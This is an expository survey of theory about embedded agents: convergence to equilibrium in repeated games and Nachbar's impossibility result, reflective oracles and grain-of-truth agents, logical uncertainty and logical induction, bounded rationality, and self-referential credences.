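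Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns finitely many players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, discounts future payoffs and plays a best reply to its beliefs. Those beliefs treat the other players' strategies as independent. If the condition above holds, then for every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability 1, play eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of play in an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own strategy. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or believe that the others are rational.

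Players who accurately forecast the course of play may still not be in equilibrium, because they can remain wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer dealt with this by constructing an equilibrium that produces almost the same course of play as the players' actual strategies.

They also gave an example of a set that contains its own best replies. It consists of strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma that all defect forever once anyone has defected. One never defects first, and each of the others cooperates until a fixed round and defects from then on. A patient player who expects its opponent to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, and the strategy that does this is also in the set. But the set is tiny and was built for this one game.

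### Learning to predict versus playing well

Nachbar asked whether players could meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition just by being open-minded. He supposed that each player takes seriously some set of strategies, chosen without reference to the game's equilibria. The set doesn't depend on the payoffs or the names of the moves, and it treats the two players alike. Giving a player more moves never removes strategies from its set. The set also contains simple variants of each of its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. For every strategy that randomises, it contains a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomising one might make. The usual limits on complexity produce sets like this, for example all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, or all strategies that a deterministic computer program can carry out.

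Nachbar proved that in matching pennies, no belief lets a player both learn to predict every opponent in such a set and have a best reply inside the set.

1. Suppose the matcher has a deterministic best reply $s$ in the set.
2. The set also contains a strategy $s'$ for the opponent that works out what $s$ would play and plays the opposite.
3. Against $s'$, the matcher loses every round. Since it can learn to predict any opponent in the set, it eventually foresees a long run of losses.
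4. It could avoid these losses on average by tossing a coin, so $s$ was not a best reply.
5. If a strategy that randomises is a best reply, so is every deterministic strategy that only makes moves it might have made. The set contains one of these, and steps 2 to 4 rule it out.

The theorem holds for every game in which neither player has a strategy that is always at least as good as the alternatives, provided the players are impatient enough. In several games, including rock-paper-scissors, it holds no matter how patient they are.

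Enlarging the set doesn't help. There are only countably many computable strategies, so a prior can give weight to all of them, but then no computable strategy is a best reply to that prior. The set of all strategies contains every best reply, but no player can learn to predict all of its members, because for any forecasting rule, some strategy always makes the move that the rule considers less likely. In the journal version, Nachbar (1997) summed up the result by saying that each player will use a strategy the other was certain it would not use. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2005) extended the result to a larger class of games.

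The theorem shows only that open-mindedness of this kind can't guarantee that learning succeeds. Norman (2022) replied that to reach equilibrium, players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He showed that this weaker requirement can be met in many of the games Nachbar considered, including coordination games, in which the players want to match each other's moves.

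Failed prediction can also be harmless. In fictitious play, a simple learning rule from 1951, each player assumes that its opponent makes each move with a fixed probability, and estimates that probability from past frequencies. In matching pennies, each player comes to believe the other is tossing a fair coin, although typically neither randomises. The long-run frequency of each move still matches the equilibrium. In some other games, players using this rule fall into cycles that an onlooker would easily spot but the players never detect.

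### Payoffs that only one player knows

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion without restricting the players' beliefs. They made each player slightly uncertain about the other's payoffs by adding a small random number to every payoff before play and telling each player only its own payoffs.

The argument is simplest when players care only about the current round. Suppose the matcher gets $1+w$ for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 for a mismatch, where $w$ is the random part. If it forecasts that the opponent will play heads with probability $p$, then heads is worth $p(2+w)-1$ and tails is worth $1-2p$. These are equal only if

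$$p=\frac{2}{4+w}.$$

If both players are good forecasters, at least one of them must be randomising. Otherwise each would foresee the other's move, and the one who was about to lose would switch. But a rational player randomises only if its two moves are exactly equal in value. The matcher's forecast can't depend on $w$, because the opponent doesn't know $w$ and so can't act on it. Each round has only finitely many possible histories, so the matcher has only finitely many possible forecasts. Because $w$ is drawn from a continuous range, there is zero probability that any of these forecasts makes the matcher's two moves exactly equal in value. So in almost every round, at least one player is forecasting badly.

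Foster and Young proved the same for players who look ahead, in any finite two-player zero-sum game where every Nash equilibrium gives each move a positive probability. If the random parts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the player's average squared error doesn't go to zero. Play also fails to approach Nash equilibrium. This holds for any method of forecasting from observed moves, Bayesian or not.

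### Reflective oracles

Players who try to predict each other by simulation can avoid an endless regress if they sometimes stop at random, as Oesterheld's program does. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed instead giving every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device.

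A question to the oracle names a program $T$ that may toss coins, an input $x$, a possible output $a$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs $a$ on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. For each program and input, the oracle's answers must fit some probabilities $q_a$ that add up to 1 over the possible outputs:

- if $p<q_a$, it answers yes;
- if $p>q_a$, it answers no;
- if $p=q_a$, it may answer at random, with any probability.

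Each $q_a$ must be at least the true probability that $T$ outputs $a$. If $T$ always produces an output, each $q_a$ equals that probability. If $T$ sometimes runs forever, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the outputs.

Such a device is possible because it can answer at random when $p=q_a$. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output heads with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs heads, and if it always answers no, the program always does, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability $r$, the program outputs heads with probability $1-r$. At $r=1/2$, this probability equals the threshold, where the oracle is allowed to randomise. This is the same fixed point that made a forecast of 1/2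 accurate for road builders who turn left with probability $1-p$. Fallenstein and her co-authors used a general fixed-point argument to prove that a single oracle can answer every such question consistently.

With the oracle's help, a program can find any of the probabilities $q_a$ to any precision by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie. It can also make optimal choices. Let $V(H)$ and $V(T)$ be the values of heads and tails, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The player writes a program that outputs heads with probability

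$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+V(H)-V(T)\bigr),$$

asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2, and plays heads if the answer is yes. If the two values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the player's move is then random too. A player that only ever maximises its expected payoff can therefore end up tossing a coin, as matching pennies requires.

### A set that contains its own best replies

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a class of environments that contains every computable environment, as well as environments that contain other Bayesian agents with priors over the same class. Leike states the key step in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For a broad range of priors over the class, a program with access to the oracle can follow the optimal policy. Unlike AIXI,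 a Bayesian agent of this kind can therefore have a grain of truth about a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself.

Leike and his co-authors also proved a convergence result for players who don't know what game they are in. Each player uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks one hypothesis at random according to its current credences, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply to the others approaches 1. Players who followed the optimal Bayesian policy might not converge, because they might decide that exploring is too dangerous and never find out that they were wrong.

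Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, argue that the 2016 work didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned players who maximise expected payoff without any artificial exploration. The new paper supplies the missing proof. A player can mix all the strategies that programs with access to the oracle can carry out into one prior. Such a program can compute both this mixture and a best reply to it, so the best reply is one of the strategies in the mixture. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies, and play in any computable repeated game approaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads with probability close to one half.

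This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the set breaks his rule about deterministic strategies. One strategy in the set uses a numbered list of all the programs that can consult the oracle. In round $t$, it queries the oracle for program $t$'s move and plays the opposite. Every deterministic program in the set is on the list, so each one has a round in which it makes a move that this strategy would never make. The strategy therefore has no deterministic counterpart in the set, and step 5 of Nachbar's proof fails.

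Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either. It covers almost all real-valued payoffs, but a program can compute only countably many payoffs, and a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of hitting one of them. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's choices about programs that run forever affect the players' exact beliefs and can therefore make two moves exactly equal in value.

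The most questionable assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify a shared one, though they suggest it might be reasonable for parts of a single mind or members of a common culture. Nachbar concluded that players who both optimise and predict must be partly coordinated before play begins, and a shared oracle provides this kind of coordination.

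### Agents that predict themselves

The players in these convergence theorems are still dualistic agents in one respect. Each learns to predict the others, but treats its own moves as coming from outside the world it is predicting. Meulemans and colleagues put the agent's own actions into the prediction. Their framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, replaces hypotheses about environments with hypotheses about universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability of a whole history $h$, including the agent's actions $a$ and what it perceives, $e$. The agent's beliefs are a mixture

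$$\rho(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t),$$

where $w(\lambda)$ is the prior weight of universe $\lambda$. The agent updates on its own actions as well as on its perceptions, so what it does can be evidence about what others will do.

Suppose an agent faces a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The agent has credence $c$ that the other player runs the same program and will make the same move, and credence $1-c$ that the other player acts independently. In either case, it considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect. Its credence that the other player cooperates is then higher by $c$ if it cooperates than if it defects. This adds $3c$ to the expected payoff of cooperating, so the agent cooperates if $c$ is greater than 1/3. An agent whose beliefs about the other player didn't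 depend on its own choice would always defect.

This is evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues defend as the rational way for embedded agents to choose. Unlike the players in program games, their agents don't need to read each other's code. They believe others are similar because their prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If two agents share a program of a million bits, a description of their universe has to include the program only once. Describing two unrelated agents of the same size takes about a million bits more. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

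Self-prediction adds to the circularity of mutual prediction, because the agent's hypotheses must include universes that contain the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a consistent predictor exists, which they call the Reflective Universal Inductor. It covers all computable universes, and also universes containing agents that use the same inductor to make their predictions. It plays the role of a reflective oracle here, giving the agents a grain of truth about each other and about themselves.

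Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The agents don't generally converge to Nash equilibrium. Two copies of one agent can therefore settle on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection.

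Such an equilibrium can depend on a false belief, because merging of opinions guarantees accurate forecasts only of what actually happens. An agent that always cooperates because it believes that if it defected, the other agent would too, never finds out whether that is true. Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which agents respond to the actual similarities between them, but they proved convergence to it only under additional conditions. A related worry applies to Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting agent. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to give it consistent beliefs about its own policy. But the argument that it learns to act optimally also requires it to be "reasonable off-policy", and they note that nobody has shown this for any class of strategies and environments.

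### What no program can compute

Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that reflective oracles exist but gave no method for finding their answers. Leike and his co-authors showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses about each of the oracle's probabilities that converges to the correct value. Wyeth and colleagues extended this result to games with more than two moves. But in general no program can determine how close its current guess is. A real machine could therefore run an approximation to one of these agents indefinitely without its owners knowing how far its choices were from the ideal agent's. Meulemans and colleagues' universal agents are also idealisations, since no program can compute their prior exactly. The team suggests that large pretrained models, which can predict actions and observations together, are the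 closest practical counterpart.

An agent that runs on a computer needs computable beliefs. Nachbar points out that a program with such beliefs can also compute a strategy as close to a best reply as its designer likes. But no program can list all and only the computable strategies, so computable beliefs must give zero weight to some of them, possibly including the opponent's. Players could still learn to predict each other if limits on computation excluded only strategies that nobody uses, but Nachbar sees no reason to expect this. Some other approaches therefore give up the grain of truth. The forum post *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's hypotheses can describe part of its environment and leave the rest open.

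## How can an agent assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not worked out?

Even if a learner's prior includes the program that another player is running, the learner may not have time to run it. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so an agent that can't compute the output in time needs a credence about it, but standard probability theory allows only credences of 0 or 1 in mathematical facts.

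### Why probability theory requires omniscience

Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with his theory, a person offered the bet would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

The requirement comes from a basic law of probability: if $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A)\le P(B)$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, arithmetic proves it, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The agent must then be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

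One defence of the laws of probability is that an agent that breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is bound to lose. But anyone who has computed the digit can make a Dutch book against an agent that gives each possible digit credence 1/10, by selling it a bet on a wrong digit. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that to do this, the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't.

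A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program would be certain of its own output. This certainty is how the five-and-ten problem begins, and it can also lead to a contradiction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a safe option that pays 1/2 and a contrary option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one, and 0 otherwise. If the agent is certain it will choose the safe option, the contrary one looks better, so it chooses that. If it is certain it will choose the contrary option, the safe one looks better, so it chooses that instead. So no logically omniscient agent can deterministically choose the best option here.

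Even without self-reference, no program can have the credences the theory requires, as Demski and Garrabrant concluded from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider credences that give every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1 and add up correctly for statements that arithmetic proves incompatible. If a program could compute these credences to any precision, it could go through all arithmetical sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, choosing the first of the two it found to have positive probability jointly with everything already accepted. This would produce a computable, consistent list that settles every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

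Mercier and colleagues also proved that some credences of this kind are limit-computable, as some reflective oracles are. One more natural condition requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that one of the first $n$ numbers has it. An agent that also meets this condition must be certain of every truth of arithmetic, provable or not, and no formula of arithmetic can even define its credences.

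### Coherence for agents that miss things

Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes without becoming paradoxical. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the difficulty concerns logical consequence in general. He proposed holding an agent only to the implications it knows about. Its credence in $B$ must be at least its credence in $A$ once it knows that $A$ implies $B$, but not before. Working out an implication is then like making an observation. However, the agent gets no guidance about $B$ before it finds the implication, when it most needs guidance.

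Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) addresses a related puzzle about science. When Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, astronomers had known for decades about a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. A Bayesian who is already certain of the shift can't become more confident in relativity by updating on it. Garber suggested that physicists became more confident because they learned that the theory implies the shift. He treated "$H$ implies $E$", where $H$ is the theory and $E$ the evidence, as an unanalysed statement, like "it is raining", so an agent can be unsure of it. His main constraint is that an agent that accepts both $H$ and "$H$ implies $E$" must accept $E$.

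Suppose a physicist gives the theory credence 0.2 and thinks it is equally likely to imply the observed shift or a different one. The theory can be true only if it implies the observed shift, so when the physicist learns that it does, their credence in the theory rises to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

This increase depends on assuming that the theory implies one shift or the other. Garber's constraint alone would allow the discovery to lower confidence in the theory. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that no approach of this kind can solve the puzzle. Garber's agent must still notice everything that follows by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Mercier and colleagues nevertheless suggest a constraint much like Garber's as a possible starting point for a computable theory.

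In 2004 Haim Gaifman defined an agent's probabilities relative to a limited set of sentences. The agent must respect only the implications it can derive using those sentences. This makes coherence achievable, but the agent no longer has a single set of credences, since its probability for a statement can change when it starts to consider other sentences.

In 1987, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern instead used a logic in which an agent either believes a statement or doesn't. The agent implicitly believes every statement that holds in all the situations it considers possible, but explicitly believes only those of these statements that it is aware of. A designer can define awareness freely, for example as covering the statements that the agent's program can settle within a minute. The logic can therefore describe almost any pattern of ignorance, but it provides no way to decide how to bet on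 statements the agent hasn't settled.

### The cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good took up Savage's question about cost. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) recounts that Good distinguished perfect rationality, which he called type I, from type II rationality, which takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes. Suppose an agent wins $1 for correctly naming a remote digit of π. A guess is worth 10 cents on average, so computing the digit is worthwhile only if it costs less than 90 cents.

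Good later used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that an agent makes in limited time and may revise by thinking further. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that such estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation too.

Deciding whether to compute the digit also takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give that decision. In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman showed that under suitable conditions this regress has a fixed point, where the agent's options already include every method of choosing among them, so adding another level changes nothing. An economist can therefore consistently describe a limited agent as making the best choice from its own point of view, but the result doesn't give the agent a procedure it could run.

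Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer, rather than the agent, look for the program that performs best on a given machine. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that such programs are generally hard to find and that the designer may run into the same paradoxes.

### Forecasting as a game

Statisticians developed another test of credences, which compares them with what happens. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance, and likewise for every other probability she gives. In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that coherent Bayesians must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. But they can be wrong. If it rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 1/2, no deterministic method is calibrated, for the same reason that no forecast was accurate for the contrary road builders.

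Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated whatever the weather, as long as the weather can't depend on the current random draw. In a simplified version by Foster, the forecaster uses only the figures 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and records how often it rained after each. A forecast of 0 can't have been too high, and a forecast of 1 can't have been too low. So unless some figure has been exactly right so far, there are two neighbouring figures where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The forecaster chooses between these two at random, with odds set so that, on average, any harm to one record is offset by an improvement in the other.

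But a calibrated forecaster can still miss obvious patterns. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated but misses the alternation. In a 2001 book, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt probability theory around a stricter test, in which a bettor looks for patterns the forecaster has missed. In each round, the forecaster announces a price $p$, and the bettor buys $s$ shares that each pay one dollar if the event happens. A negative $s$ means selling. The bettor gains $s(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The bettor starts with one dollar and must never risk going into debt. The more the bettor's money grows, the stronger the evidence against the forecasts.

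Suppose the forecaster always gives heads probability 1/2, but 600 of 1,000 tosses land heads. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes a fifth of their money on heads at each toss. Each head multiplies their money by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8, so they end with more than $500 million.

In 2005 Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer showed that a forecaster who knows the bettor's strategy can often prevent this. Suppose the number of shares the bettor buys, $s(p)$, varies continuously with the price. If $s(p)$ is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price and no bet takes place. If the bettor would buy at every price, the forecaster announces 1, and if the bettor would sell at every price, the forecaster announces 0. In all three cases the bettor's gain, $s(p)(y-p)$, is never positive. The argument doesn't assume that the events are random, so it also applies to facts about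 the digits of π.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a game of this kind to assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language. On day $n$, the agent's credence in a sentence $\varphi$ is the price $P_n(\varphi)$ of a share that is worth $1 if $\varphi$ is true. Traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices while a slow theorem prover outputs a growing list of proved sentences.

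A trader can make a profit even if nobody ever proves or refutes the sentences involved. If a share in $\varphi$ and a share in "not $\varphi$" each cost 40 cents, a trader who buys both gains 20 cents either way. To keep score, let $\mathcal W_n$ be the set of ways to label sentences true or false that fit the list on day $n$ and respect "and", "or" and "not". Let $V_n(w)$ be the trader's total gain or loss so far if labelling $w$ is correct. The trader exploits the agent if

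$$\inf_{n,\;w\in\mathcal W_n}V_n(w)>-\infty\quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{n,\;w\in\mathcal W_n}V_n(w)=\infty,$$

that is, if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. **The agent is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time exploits it.** (Polynomial time means that the number of steps needed on day $n$ is at most some fixed power of $n$, up to a constant factor.) This weakens the ban on Dutch books, because a bookmaker who uses a slow computation to find the agent's mistakes doesn't count.

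Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this criterion for any theorem prover. The construction has three steps.

1. List all the efficient traders. Since nobody knows how much each might lose, run a copy of trader $k$ with every whole-dollar budget $b$, and stop the copy from making trades that could lose more than $b$.
2. Scale the trades of each copy by $2^{-k-b}$ and add them together. The combined trader can never lose more than $\sum_{k,b} b\,2^{-k-b}=2$ dollars.
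3. On day $n$, look for prices at which the combined trader's purchases and sales could gain it at most $2^{-n}$ dollars. Such prices exist by a fixed-point argument like the one for a single bettor, because traders must respond continuously to prices.

The combined trader therefore never gains more than $1 in total. If some trader could exploit these prices, its copy with a large enough budget would have unlimited possible gains. The other copies could lose at most $2 between them, so the combined trader's possible gains would also be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit.

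Among other things, this criterion guarantees that the prices converge and are coherent in the limit. The limiting prices are therefore an example of the limit-computable credences that Mercier and colleagues discuss. If the theorem prover can never prove or refute a sentence, that sentence's price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. If a self-referential sentence is true only if its own price is below some threshold, its price settles near that threshold.

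Logical inductors can also become confident in theorems long before their theorem prover proves them. Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, without proofs, and the theorem prover takes $2^n$ days to reach the $n$th theorem. The agent's price for the $n$th theorem on day $n$ still approaches $1. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced theorems and profit when they were proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

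Where no efficient method finds a pattern, the agent learns the frequencies. If no efficient method beats chance at guessing the $2^n$th digit of π, the probability the agent assigns on day $n$ to "the $2^n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10%. Savage's theory couldn't give this answer. Given an efficiently generated series of programs that never halt, the agent also learns not to expect them to halt within any computable time limit. Levine suggests using a logical inductor in program games. FairBot can only prove or fail to prove that its opponent cooperates, but a logical inductor could estimate how likely cooperation is before any proof is available.

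None of these guarantees comes with a useful time limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on the speed of convergence are poor. An agent could set nonsensical prices for the first billion days and still meet the criterion for a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in any finite number of days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* adds that the theory doesn't provide estimates of how much computation particular tasks will need.

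The criterion also does not determine one correct price for an unproved statement on a given day. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) built a separate model of fair bets on unproved statements and concluded that arguments short of proof would always be partly subjective.

### From credences to choices

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues report that using those probabilities to maximise expected utility fails because it is hard to say what rewards the untaken options would have given. Their theory avoids this problem by using only the rewards the agent actually receives.

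In each round $t$, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward $h_t$. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent collects this evidence by following the hypothesis in a set of test rounds $M$. Over the rounds in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, its record $\sum_{t\in M,\,t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$ must fall towards minus infinity.

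Suppose that in each round the agent can take the $2^t$th binary digit of π as its reward or accept a known amount $x_t$. The hypothesis that accepting $x_t$ pays $x_t$ is always right, so the agent's estimate of its reward must eventually stay at or above $x_t$. If the agent can't predict the digits, the hypothesis that taking the digit pays slightly less than 1/2 underestimates the average reward, so the agent's estimate must also approach at least 1/2. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn the larger of $x_t$ and 1/2 on average. To do this, it must take the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the known amount when $x_t$ is above 1/2, in almost every round.

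For the same reason, the agent learns to take the safe option in the choice that defeated the omniscient agent. Theories of learning that measure regret would count this as a failure because the other option "would have" yielded 1 in every round, even though no agent that takes that option ever receives the 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues also showed how to build such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. To give them further chances, the agent pays each one a small allowance, such as $1/(ti^2)$ to hypothesis $i$ in round $t$. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses in round 1,000 is only about 0.0016.

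Agents of this kind learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. When two of them play the same game repeatedly, each caring only about the current round, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes mutual cooperation, but they can also settle on other patterns, so cooperation isn't guaranteed.

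The theory shares logical induction's main weakness, which is that its guarantees hold only in the limit. The agent also ignores how its choices affect later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit can't itself run within that limit, although the extra factor in its running time can grow as slowly as the designer likes.

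## Can an agent have coherent beliefs about its own beliefs?

An embedded agent's credences are stored in the world, so the agent can have credences about them. The truth of some statements depends on how confident the agent is in them. Logicians first encountered the difficulty with this kind of self-reference in the theory of truth.

### Truth in its own language

The liar sentence is "this sentence is not true". If it is true, then what it states holds, so it isn't true. If it isn't true, then what it states holds, so it is true.

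In the 1930s Alfred Tarski turned this paradox into a theorem. Suppose some formula $T$ of arithmetic picked out the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. Then $T(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)\leftrightarrow\varphi$ would hold for every sentence $\varphi$, where $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is the code number of $\varphi$. Gödel's method of building self-referring sentences gives a sentence $\lambda$ equivalent to $\neg T(\ulcorner\lambda\urcorner)$. Substituting $\lambda$ for $\varphi$ yields a contradiction, so there is no such formula. Tarski's remedy was a hierarchy of languages, each able to describe truth only in the languages below it.

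Saul Kripke objected in 1975 that English has one word "true", not a series of them, and that unlucky facts can make an ordinary sentence paradoxical. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) makes the same point about credences. Suppose a candidate named Smith announces that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins the election, he was talking about his confidence in his own announcement, although he didn't know it. An embedded agent therefore can't avoid such statements just by checking their wording.

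Kripke's solution evaluates sentences in stages. It begins with sentences that don't mention truth, such as "0 = 0". The next stage can evaluate "'0 = 0' is true", and so on. Later stages never reverse earlier verdicts, so the process reaches a fixed point where another stage adds nothing. "Either 0 = 0 or the liar sentence is true" comes out true because its first half is true, but the liar sentence itself never gets a verdict. The language contains its own word for truth, but the solution is partial because that word applies neither to the liar sentence nor to its negation.

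### A statement that depends on your credence in it

Now let $L$ be a statement that is true exactly when your credence in it is below 1/2:

$$L\leftrightarrow P(L)<\tfrac12.$$

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is very bad at pretending. She will get the promotion exactly when her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

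Whatever credence you choose, it will be at least 1/2 away from the truth, because $L$ is true if your credence is below 1/2 and false otherwise. If you are certain of the equivalence above and of what your credence in $L$ is, you cannot be coherent. If you know that your credence is below 1/2, you can infer $L$, so your credence should be 1. If you know that it is 1/2 or more, you can infer that $L$ is false, so your credence should be 0. An agent that faces $L$ therefore has to give up coherence or one of the two certainties.

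### Giving up coherence

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that the agent may have to give up coherence. He was criticising the accuracy argument for probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability. The argument, as summarised in *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection*, is that for any credences that break these laws, some others are guaranteed to be more accurate. Suppose you have credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If we measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances from the truth values, yours is $0.4^2+0.6^2=0.52$ whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5 in both cases, so they are more accurate.

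The argument compares two sets of credences while holding the facts fixed, but Caie pointed out that changing an agent's credence in $L$ can change whether $L$ is true. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in $L$ and 1 in its negation. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.5. $L$ is then false, so their inaccuracy is $0.25+0=0.25$. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would have an inaccuracy of 0.125 if $L$ stayed false, but adopting them would make $L$ true, and their inaccuracy would be 1.125. The best coherent credences, 1/2 and 1/2, have an inaccuracy of 0.5. On Caie's view, an agent should compare credences by how accurate they would be if it held them, so here it should be incoherent.

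Campbell-Moore showed that this standard can also require negative credences, different credences in logically equivalent statements, and mistaken beliefs about one's own credences. What it requires also depends on how we measure inaccuracy. She rejects the standard and proposes that an agent judge possible credences by how accurate they seem given its current credences.

This standard doesn't reward incoherence, but an agent who follows it may never settle on a credence. If Alice knows her credence is 0.3, she expects the promotion, so a credence of 1 looks best. Once she moves to 1, she expects to be passed over, so 0 looks best. The man in Damascus has the same problem, since he wants to change cities whenever he settles on one.

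The other standard argument for coherence, which appeals to sure losses, doesn't help here. If your credence in $L$ is 1/2 or more, you will pay at least 50 cents for a $1 bet on $L$ and lose the bet. If your credence is lower, you will sell that bet for less than 50 cents and pay out $1. You lose at least 50 cents either way, even if you are coherent. Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent shouldn't bet according to its credences in such cases.

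### Giving up something else

Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational agent should never believe that its credences run opposite to the truth. On their view, Alice should doubt what she has heard about her boss. But Campbell-Moore notes that this reply fails when the equivalence is a theorem. It is a theorem of arithmetic that some sentence is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below 1/2, and an agent that accepts arithmetic can't doubt this the way Alice can doubt what she has heard.

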